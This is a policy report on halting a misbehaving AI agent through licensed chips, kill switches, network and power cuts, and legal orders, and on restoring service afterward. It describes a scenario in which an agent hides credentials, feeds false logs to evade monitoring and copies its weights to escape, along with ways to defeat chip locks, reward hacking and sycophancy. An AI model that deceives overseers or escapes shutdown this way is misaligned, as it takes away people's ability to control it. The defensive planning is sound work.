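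CNAS argued that companies had already built much of this. iPhones use hardware checks to keep out unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. In a small demonstration in November 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorized use of an AI model (CNAS, 2024). An operating license would lock the chip itself rather than a model.

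In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious design that could enforce more detailed rules than on or off. The team expanded it into three reports for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, beginning with *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). A second processor, sealed in a box with the AI chip, would monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out. It could, for instance, count the computation in a training run and halt the run at an agreed limit. Opening the box would erase the secrets stored inside and could permanently disable the chip.

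*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these devices conceptual and recommends working on simpler licensing at the same time. Petrie and colleagues expect some version to be feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

Petrie's September 2025 proposal for embedded off-switches removes the box and spreads the license check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each generate their own random numbers, check their own licenses and control one essential function, such as routing data. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

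Ansari compares the two designs. A sealed box is easier to harden, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data passed through a second processor. Security blocks avoid the single point of failure but are spread across the chip and exposed. The cheapest option, adapting the performance counters that H100s already have, is the weakest, because engineers designed those counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware can access them.

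### What is ready for an emergency

Barnett and colleagues rate eight measures for controlling computing power. They give the top rating, for measures with no technological hurdles, to limits on training computation and controls at data centers. They give the middle rating to limits on model capabilities, rules for choosing which data centers to monitor, and chips that can run models but not train them. They give the lowest rating to enforcement through special hardware, monitoring by software, and controls on consumer computers.

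Their examples of data-center controls include "chip kill-switches", which seems to contradict Ansari's rating, but the two are probably describing different kinds of switch. An operator who cooperates can cut off its own chips with existing equipment, while Ansari assesses a switch that must work when the owner is trying to defeat it.

Barnett and colleagues name emergency measures that locate chips, control their use and limit the spread of models. They consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system confined to data centers, but doubt that a shutdown is feasible once the system has spread to personal computers. Since the special hardware doesn't exist, an authority facing an emergency today would have to rely on data-center operators.

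### Chips already sold

A legal mandate would normally apply only to new chips. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates that add an early form of license to exported chips, and Petrie has designed such an update using security hardware the chips already have. But an owner who expects to lose a license has a strong reason to refuse the update. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

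Rapid growth helps, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. Petrie cites a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every 10 months. If every new chip had the mechanism and no old chip retired, the share of computing power covered after *t* months of sales would be

share = 1 − 2^(−*t*/10)

Barnett and colleagues, also writing in 2025, cite a faster forecast of tenfold growth in two years for AI computing as a whole.

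| Share of computing power covered | If the stock doubles every 10 months | If it grows tenfold in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 33 months | 24 months |
| 99% | 66 months | 48 months |

Chip companies would have to develop the mechanism first, which CNAS expected to take between 18 months and four years. At the slower growth rate, a mandate would cover 90% of computing power about four to seven years after work began. If growth slowed further, to a doubling every 20 months, reaching that share would take five and a half years of sales after development. Chips from countries that ignored the mandate would permanently keep the worldwide share lower.

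The remaining 10% would still be a lot of computing power. If the mechanism took four years to develop and the stock of chips grew at the slower rate, the chips without it would have 28 times as much computing power as all Nvidia chips in use today by the time the first licensed chip went on sale.

### Physical tampering

An owner with physical access to the chip can attack the lock directly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that makers of commercial AI chips do not design against physical attacks.

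Petrie argues that the number of blocks would make this attack difficult. Attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of several thousand blocks without damaging the working circuits right beside them. The features on a modern AI chip are also smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defenses against two cheaper attacks: measuring a circuit's power use to work out its secrets, and disturbing its power supply so that it skips a check. The first doesn't threaten Petrie's main design, because its blocks hold only a public key and no secrets. To counter the second, Petrie would add detectors and have the blocks run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't make them all skip a check.

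The protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid the rules to attack mainly through software, which existing protections can largely handle. A government laboratory could edit the circuits of a few chips but not thousands, so it would do better to plant a flaw during design or manufacturing that would spread to a whole production run. Petrie proposes checking for such flaws by auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still lists protection against state attackers as an open problem.

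For some uses, CNAS and Ansari would both accept a lower standard, which requires only that tampering leave marks an inspector can find. Nuclear inspections work in a similar way. The standard suits data centers that admit inspectors, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips in a building the inspectors don't know about.

### Stolen keys and failed renewals

A thief who copied the signing key could issue unlimited licenses. Petrie would keep the key in special security hardware, require several parties to cooperate to use it, and give each batch of chips a different key. Separate keys are essential because his design wires the public key permanently into each chip. If someone stole a batch's signing key, the issuer could not replace the matching public key in chips already sold, and those chips would no longer have a working off-switch.

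If an attacker destroyed every copy of a key, all the chips in the batch would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, although each backup gives a thief another target.

Renewal can also fail without an attack, as it can for the shop devices. In Petrie's examples, a million chips have a thousand blocks each, and each block is renewed twice a day. That comes to about 23,000 signatures a second, so the issuer would need a large and reliable service. If the network failed, licenses lasting several days would give operators time to use a satellite link or carry the data on a storage device.

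Long licenses would not help after a power cut, however, because the chips restart with an allowance of zero. If a storm cut both electricity and communications in Frankfurt, the developer could run its servers on generators but would have no working AI chips until someone delivered new licenses for all of them.

### Small models and harmless workloads

Operating licenses would not stop the small models in the shops, because CNAS proposes them mainly for data-center chips. Consumer graphics chips would have limited controls if the United States restricted their export.

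Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips at a time. That is a reasonable goal for stopping a very large service or the training of a leading model, but eight unlicensed H100s are enough to run a large open-weight model.

A license also covers everything the chip does, and the chip performs much the same multiplications whether a model is ordering umbrellas or attacking a bank. If the licenses for the developer's Frankfurt chips lapsed because of the shop agent, every other customer on those chips would lose service too. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive way to halt an incident. For the shop agent, that would be suspending the German firm's account.

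The same is true of slowing a chip. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, pairs it with ordinary limits on how many requests a service accepts. The US developer can already set such a limit for one customer.

More selective hardware may be possible. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to hide their training. Even perfect accuracy would only show whether chips were being used for training, not whether the work was dangerous. Petrie suggests that future licenses could permit only particular models or approved workloads. That could keep a banned model off licensed chips, but it would not catch the shop agent, which uses an approved model and whose fault is in a program on another company's server.

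### Nvidia's objections and Chinese suspicion

Nvidia rejects kill switches in chips. In August 2025 it published a post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber wrote that a switch wired into a chip would be a flaw that hackers could exploit and users could not remove. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. CT scanners and air-traffic radar also use Nvidia's chips, so a mistaken shutdown could endanger people. Reber does not object to optional software that the user controls, such as a remote wipe.

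Part of this argument concerns secret access, which the main proposals don't involve. CNAS rules out hidden monitoring and backdoors, and a license required by a published law would not be secret. Most proposals concern data-center chips, so they would also leave out medical scanners. Reber's point about a single weakness is stronger, because Petrie's thousands of blocks protect against an attack on the chip, but whoever holds the signing key controls them all.

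CNAS (2024) had already argued that hardware controls can be good or bad depending on their design. It gave Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example. This module in iPhones and MacBooks accepts only legitimate firmware and helps deter theft. It shows that a company can build a reliable lock and sell it widely. But the Secure Enclave protects the owner, whereas an operating license lets someone else overrule the owner, which is the point of the parking-brake comparison.

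Nvidia has since built a hardware control called Sentry, which it announced in September 2026. Sentry monitors AI agents from a separate processor and, according to the company, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent leaves its permitted boundaries. *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026) describes it as a safety net that enforces preset rules, not a universal off switch. Sentry is consistent with Reber's post as long as customers choose whether to use it and set its rules. It shows that Nvidia now considers it useful to stop AI through hardware that the AI can't reach, so the remaining disagreement is about who gives the order to stop.

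Chinese officials suspect that American chips already contain such controls. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that the company was also under pressure from some American lawmakers, who were asking for this kind of access.

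A real operating license would confirm the suspicion. Chinese buyers would have a strong reason to choose Chinese chips, which would not need an American signature. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules speed up the growth of the rival country's own chip industry. The license could therefore leave the United States with fewer chips in China to control.

### Who should sign the licenses

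Who signs the chips' licenses determines which mistake is more likely: a wrongful shutdown, where chips stop although they should keep running, or a blocked shutdown, where someone keeps renewing the licenses of chips that should stop.

A manufacturer would probably block too many shutdowns. It knows the chips and their buyers, but each refusal to sign would lose it a customer and make other buyers nervous. Its own government could also put pressure on it. A chip maker that received a letter like the one the Commerce Department sent Anthropic might stop signing within hours. The American government could then in practice make the decision for foreign customers, even though the manufacturer formally controls the signature.

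If the US government signed the licenses itself, it could refuse renewal without persuading a company. It could also refuse during a trade dispute. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote shutdown. Even chips that a foreign company owns outright would need the license, so a German-owned cloud running American chips would still depend on Washington.

Several governments could share control over the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider their hardware's advantages most distinctive for international agreements, and the wider project proposes licenses that need approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. Ansari compares such schemes to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the start of a large training run, because no country could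 begin one alone. But chips already in use run only while the signatures keep coming, so if every state must sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing.

If *n* states hold keys and a license needs *k* signatures, a wrongful shutdown happens when more than *n* − *k* states withhold their signatures without good reason. A blocked shutdown happens when at least *k* states keep signing when the chips should stop. In the table, each signer is assumed to wrongly refuse 5% of the time, to wrongly keep signing 20% of the time when a halt is justified, and to decide independently of the others.

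| Signatures required | Wrongful shutdown | Blocked shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 5% | 20% |
| All of five | 23% | 0.03% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 6% |
| Any one of five | Less than 0.001% | 67% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Requiring all five signatures almost guarantees that a justified halt will happen, but it also causes many mistaken ones. Accepting any single signature makes mistaken halts rare, but a justified halt often won't happen. A majority rule is better than having one state as the sole signer, both at allowing justified halts and at avoiding mistaken ones, provided the states decide independently. If three of the five always followed the United States, the United States would effectively decide alone.

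Nobody has built a joint system for AI chips, and Ansari gives joint signing the lowest rating, speculative. One open question is what to do when a state doesn't answer. If silence counts as a refusal, a broken server in one state could help shut down chips everywhere. If it counts as consent, an attacker could keep dangerous chips running by blocking a state's refusal.

These rules would determine who could shut down the developer's data center in Frankfurt. If its chips needed both an American and a German signature to keep running, Germany could halt them, but the United States still could too. Germany could protect the chips from an American shutdown only if its own signature were enough to keep them running. It could then also keep them running when the United States had good reason to stop them.

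## Cutting the network or the electricity

No AI chip on sale today needs a license to run, but every chip needs electricity, and an agent needs a network connection to affect anything outside its own building. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its power. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly, and that the grid is at best a weak fallback.

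The white paper covers only American authority over the places where US developers or their customers run leading models, and leaves out international coordination. Colgan and colleagues add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can restart elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

### Why electricity comes last

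Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
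| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, the data center operator | Someone misses a path, or the law does not fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

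Disconnecting a site from the grid is the last resort because it is the most expensive and least precise response. It can cut power to machines belonging to hundreds of companies, whereas revoking a credential may affect only a single agent.

Officials would need to cut the electricity only if the earlier steps had failed. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or be unable to act. The agent might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. People might also fail to agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable agent could cause all four of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. The risk of all four coinciding would therefore be much higher than the one in 10,000 expected if each had an independent 10% chance of happening.

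### An agent its developer cannot stop

In the white paper's main scenario, a developer licenses its model's weights to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their machines. The license governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or its servers. The scenario does not involve a threat to civilization, because officials might ignore legal obstacles in such an emergency.

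Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of the credentials to revoke. It extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

A power cut could help here because the model runs in one identifiable building, but only as long as the model stays there. An agent with access to hundreds of organizations might find one with a suitable server and copy its weights to that server. The power cut would then have to come before the copying finished.

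The white paper would not cover the shop agent's surplus orders. Colgan and colleagues exclude ordinary malfunctions and deliberate misuse because in both cases an authority can order the owner to act.

### How a data center keeps running without the grid

Even if officials find the right building, it probably has its own power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains how this works in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply takes over instantly. In many data centers this is a bank of batteries that runs the machines until a generator starts. Others use a spinning flywheel, whose stored energy keeps the machines on while a diesel engine starts.

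The generators can then run until their fuel runs out. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per liter, so a 20-megawatt (MW) data center burns about 5,000 liters an hour. A store of 240,000 liters would last 48 hours, and trucks could bring more, so an authority would have to stop fuel deliveries too. Some AI data centers also have their own power plants. xAI, for example, has run its site in Memphis partly on gas turbines, which a utility can't switch off by disconnecting the site from the grid.

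Colgan and colleagues note that backup power has recently kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centers with a combined load of about 1,500 MW switched to backup power. Many had equipment that typically disconnects them from the grid after three disturbances within a minute, until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC found that about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

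A similar event on 17 February 2025 also involved about 1,500 MW, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. The largest came on 22 July 2026, after a mechanical failure on a line in Northern Virginia. About 3,800 MW of data centers switched to backup power, nearly 4% of the load PJM was serving. When the first group switched, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to switch. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

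These events show that large data centers can leave the grid without warning and keep running for hours, but not how long they could last if an authority also blocked their fuel supply.

They also show that a deliberate disconnection could disturb other customers' electricity, because voltage and frequency rise when a large customer suddenly disconnects. An authority would need to plan the cut with the grid operator. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centers. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals in November. PJM is concerned that data centers leave the grid too readily during brief faults. Solving that problem would not stop them from running on their own generators when a utility disconnects them.

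Cutting the power works better closer to the machines. The utility's switch is on the grid side of the batteries and generators, so they take over when the utility opens it. The data center operator can open a breaker between this backup supply and one customer's racks. Those machines then stop at once, or within minutes if the racks contain their own batteries. Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off button for firefighters, which stops everything in the room. Cutting the power at the fourth rung of the ladder is therefore more reliable than at the sixth, provided that the operator cooperates or someone can enter the building.

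### Isolating a data center from the network

Cutting the network can stop an agent from acting on the outside world without turning off its machines. There are three main places to do this.

Every cable into a data center passes through equipment that the operator can reach, so the operator can unplug one customer and leave the others connected. This is the most complete method, but an agent may still have a wireless link or a connection through another customer's machines.

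A **transit provider** carries a network's traffic to the rest of the internet. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighboring networks which addresses they can reach. The transit provider can withdraw its announcements for the agent's addresses, and other networks then stop sending traffic for those addresses through that provider.

Many networks connect at an internet exchange to pass traffic directly to one another. The exchange can disconnect the agent's host, but the host can usually send the same traffic through a transit provider or a private cable.

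One missed path can keep a site connected, because routers automatically search for another route. If a site has eight paths and an authority has an independent 95% chance of blocking each one, its chance of blocking all eight is only 66%.

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several botnets. In November 2008 its two main internet providers cut it off, and spam worldwide fell by more than half. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through a third provider. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used those hours to move their control system to servers elsewhere.

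The shop agent can keep sending orders over a slow remaining connection. If each order takes 2 kilobytes, sending 40 a minute uses about 11 kilobits per second, less than an old dial-up modem could carry. Moving a large model is much harder, since copying 405 gigabytes of weights takes about five and a half minutes over a 10-gigabit connection but 45 hours over a 20-megabit satellite link. An incomplete disconnection may therefore considerably delay an agent from copying itself elsewhere, even if it does not stop the agent from sending orders.

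### US legal routes

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown. The takedown of the Rustock botnet is a precedent. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a federal court order against the botnet's unknown operators. Microsoft then seized the botnet's control servers from hosting companies in seven American cities, with US marshals present, while internet providers blocked its addresses. The order worked against several companies at once, but Microsoft had spent months investigating before it acted.

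In the white paper's scenario, the US attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction against continuing wire fraud, based on the false consulting fees. The injunction would most obviously name the firm and the data center operator. An order to the utility would be more unusual, since supplying electricity to a customer is not wrongdoing. The All Writs Act of 1789 sometimes lets a judge require an outsider to help carry out a court's orders. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order that a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. It is much less clear whether a judge could use it to cut off a whole data center's electricity.

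Emergency energy laws are poorly suited to cutting off an agent's power because their purpose is to keep the grid working. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency. Section 215A allows orders to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency, which a cyberattack can justify. Section 215A might apply if the agent were attacking utilities, but not if it were only stealing from hospitals.

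Authorities can already reduce data centers' use of the grid during shortages. Utility Dive's *Grid Resiliency* lists an emergency approval for PJM to curtail data centers in hot weather. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator tell large customers to reduce demand or switch to backup generators. A customer can comply with such an instruction and keep computing, so it would do little to stop an AI agent.

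Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers to force a network disconnection as ill-suited, untested or both. For example, section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. An agent that defrauds a few hundred organizations would hardly justify such a proclamation.

Current kill-switch bills don't solve this problem because they focus on who should decide to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues argue that the bills neglect how to carry out that decision.

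### Harm to other customers and to the evidence

Police have disrupted unrelated businesses even when they wanted only one customer's machines. In June 2011 FBI agents searching a data center in Reston, Virginia, took servers that dozens of other customers were using, according to the hosting company.

A power cut can disrupt services well beyond the building. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon took more than 600 online systems offline, including postal banking and mobile identity cards. The fire directly damaged fewer than 100 of them, and officials had shut down most of the rest to protect them from heat. Before cutting power, an authority should ask the operator which hospitals, payment companies and emergency services use the site and, if the danger allows, give them time to switch to other systems.

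A power cut also erases the evidence in a server's working memory, such as the agent's recent instructions and the keys it was using. If the disk is encrypted, investigators may lose the key they need to read it. Cutting the network first gives them a chance to copy the memory while the agent can't reach outsiders. But an agent that is still running may delete its logs, so investigators should start copying immediately.

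### Last-resort global measures

All these steps can only be taken against a building or a company. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do alone if an AI system had spread worldwide and threatened an imminent catastrophe.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. A single explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a metal-sided building without windows would reduce the field inside to about a tenth, so the data centers might survive while the pulse damaged the power grid. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions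 for the start of a war. Vermeer considers this highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, and notes that cutting power to a known group of data centers would probably be better.

Another option is to shut down the internet. If the largest network providers all withdrew their BGP announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to shut down. Twelve organizations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.

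Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, since it has more than 1,500 exchanges and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would remain. People would also lose the connections they use to run hospitals, banks and infrastructure, and to coordinate their response. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and someone would still have to remove every copy.

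Vermeer also considers releasing other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to find and delete that system. He thinks these are more likely to work but calls them highly speculative, and people could lose control of these programs too. He concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important.

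That conclusion is convincing for a system that has already spread everywhere, but less informative about local measures, which Vermeer deliberately left out. His comparison suggests that acting early, while officials can still identify the buildings involved, would cause far less damage.

### Planning before an emergency

An early response requires agreement on when an emergency has begun. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for this. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practice them regularly.

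*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a massive cyberattack. Partway through, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Their preferred responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and some of those responses were incompatible.

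Participants wanted a plan to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down, and said the United States had not thought this through or built the capabilities it would need. The exercises lasted only two hours each, so they are better evidence of what officials would lack than of which response would succeed. Smith and colleagues also report calls for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would make a network cut less damaging.

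*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, it argues for investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. Power cuts belong in plans for the costly but recoverable incidents. A practical plan for a large data center would include its network paths, fuel supplies, the location of each tenant's breakers, and the people who can operate those breakers at night.

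### Where a power cut would help with the shop agent

Disconnecting the developer's Virginia data center from the grid would achieve very little. Its generators would probably keep the large model running, and if they failed, the agent's requests would go to Frankfurt or Singapore.

The program in Ireland is a better target, because it normally runs on one server. If the host can't stop it through the usual cloud tools, a technician can unplug the server's network connection, copy its memory and then switch off its power. This halts the payments unless a standby server takes over.

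Cutting the power is most useful for stopping the shop devices that are offline, because unlike a data center they have no generator. A shopkeeper can just unplug the device and remove any battery. Orders stored on the device will still be there when someone turns it back on.

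## Restoring service and undoing what the workload did

Once the shop agent has stopped, the German firm still has three separate tasks. It has to restart the service for its shops, return the agent to a version without the fault, and undo what the agent did.

Restoring service doesn't necessarily undo all the damage. After a cyberattack in 2025, the US state of Nevada had all its services running again in 28 days but recovered only about 90% of the affected data, according to the state's *Nevada completes 28 day recovery from statewide cyber incident*.

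### Saved versions and recovery targets

During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and anything else needed to resume from that point. If training goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint but loses the training done since. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

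A snapshot is a full copy of a database or a server's disk at one moment. A transaction log lists every later change in order. With both, an engineer can rebuild the database as it stood at any moment the log covers.

Version pinning makes a program use one exact version of a model or other software instead of the newest. If the German firm pins its agent to the large model's March version, an April update can't change how the agent behaves. But the firm can use the March version only as long as the US developer offers it. Going back to an old version also won't fix a fault in the agent's saved memory, which the firm has to restore separately.

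Engineers usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest a service may stay down. The recovery point objective is how much recent work the operator is willing to lose, measured in time. If the operator takes daily snapshots and keeps no log, a disk failure can erase up to 24 hours of work.

A faulty agent can cause more data loss, because the firm needs a snapshot from before the fault began. If the firm takes a snapshot every *S* hours and notices the fault *T* hours after it began, the last clean snapshot is between *T* and *T* + *S* hours old. If the fault goes unnoticed for 72 hours, that snapshot could be up to 96 hours old with daily snapshots, or 73 with hourly ones. Noticing the fault two days sooner would reduce the maximum with daily snapshots to 48 hours, which helps more than switching to hourly snapshots.

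### Sorting 1,000 changes

Suppose the firm took a snapshot at 14:00, just before an update introduced a fault, and halted the agent at 14:25. At 40 changes a minute, the agent made 1,000 changes after the last trusted snapshot.

| What the agent did | Number | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Changed stock counts and draft orders that no outsider has seen | 700 | Restore the old values |
| Paid suppliers | 150 | Ask for the money back |
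| Sold goods to customers | 120 | Refund anyone who paid too much |
| Emailed suppliers' confidential prices to their competitors | 28 | Ask the recipients to delete the emails |
| Posted a password on a public website | 1 | Change the password |
| Uploaded the weights of the firm's own model to a public website | 1 | Ask the website to remove them |

The firm can fully restore only the first 700. It needs to offset wrong payments and sales with new actions, called compensating actions, such as a refund for a payment. These can fail, for example if a supplier has gone bankrupt.

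Nobody can undo the last 30 changes. A new password keeps intruders out, but it doesn't recover what they copied with the old one. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep running the model.

Restoring the 14:00 snapshot would erase more correct changes than mistakes. Suppose only 60 of the 700 internal changes were wrong, and the shops' tills and staff added 4,000 correct records to the same database during those 25 minutes. The records of the agent's 270 payments and sales bring the total to 4,970 new entries, and restoring the snapshot would erase all of them to remove 60. The firm would also lose its record of payments that had already left the bank, so it might pay some suppliers twice.

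A safer method is to restore the snapshot on a separate server and replay the transaction log without the 60 bad entries. Someone still has to check the later entries that depended on the bad ones. If the agent wrongly recorded that a shop had no umbrellas, an employee may have ordered more by hand. Replaying the log would keep that order, although the shop doesn't need it.

Perez proposes making fewer actions final. For some actions, the law could require a delay between the instruction and the irreversible effect, during which a bank holds a transfer or an email system holds a message. If the firm had held supplier payments, outside emails and uploads for 30 minutes, it could have cancelled 180 of the 300 changes that it can't simply restore. Such delays slow a service down, and customers at a till won't wait 30 minutes. Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the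 wait, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

### OpenAI's withdrawn model update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

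This rollback was fairly easy because OpenAI had the old version and controlled the service, but it still took a day. It did not help users who had already acted on bad advice. Microsoft's internal standard for AI systems, which Perez includes in his survey, requires developers to describe their rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. The German firm would need the same figure from the US developer to know how long its shops might have to rely on the small model.

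The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, so running them again on a repaired model would have shown little about whether the sycophancy was fixed. To show that a repair worked, a developer needs a test that the faulty version fails.

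### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its security software. The file was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that these were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

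Withdrawing the file helped only the computers that had not yet loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* told customers that machines without the problem needed no action. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. According to an anonymous case study, *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, technicians had to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file by hand, and many encrypted machines needed their own recovery key.

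By 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors (its programs on customers' machines) online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this suggests a nearly complete recovery. But it includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show what share of the 8.5 million crashed machines had recovered.

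A bad update to the small model's software could do the same to the shop devices. If each repair took 15 minutes, 10,000 devices would need 2,500 hours of work, plus travel. The firm could avoid most of this by keeping the last working version on every device, with a separate small program that restores it after three failed starts. It could also send each update to 100 devices first and wait a day before sending it to the rest.

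### The Daejeon data center fire

After the 2025 battery fire at the Daejeon data center, South Korean officials had to recover 96 systems the fire had destroyed and 551 they had shut down, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). The government later raised the total to 709.

*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, describes the recovery from the fire. Officials finished shutting everything down early on 27 September. They had to restore cooling first and then the network and security equipment, so they began recovering the systems themselves only on the evening of 28 September. They had restored 693 systems in Daejeon by 14 November. They moved the other 16 to a center in Daegu and finished the recovery on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

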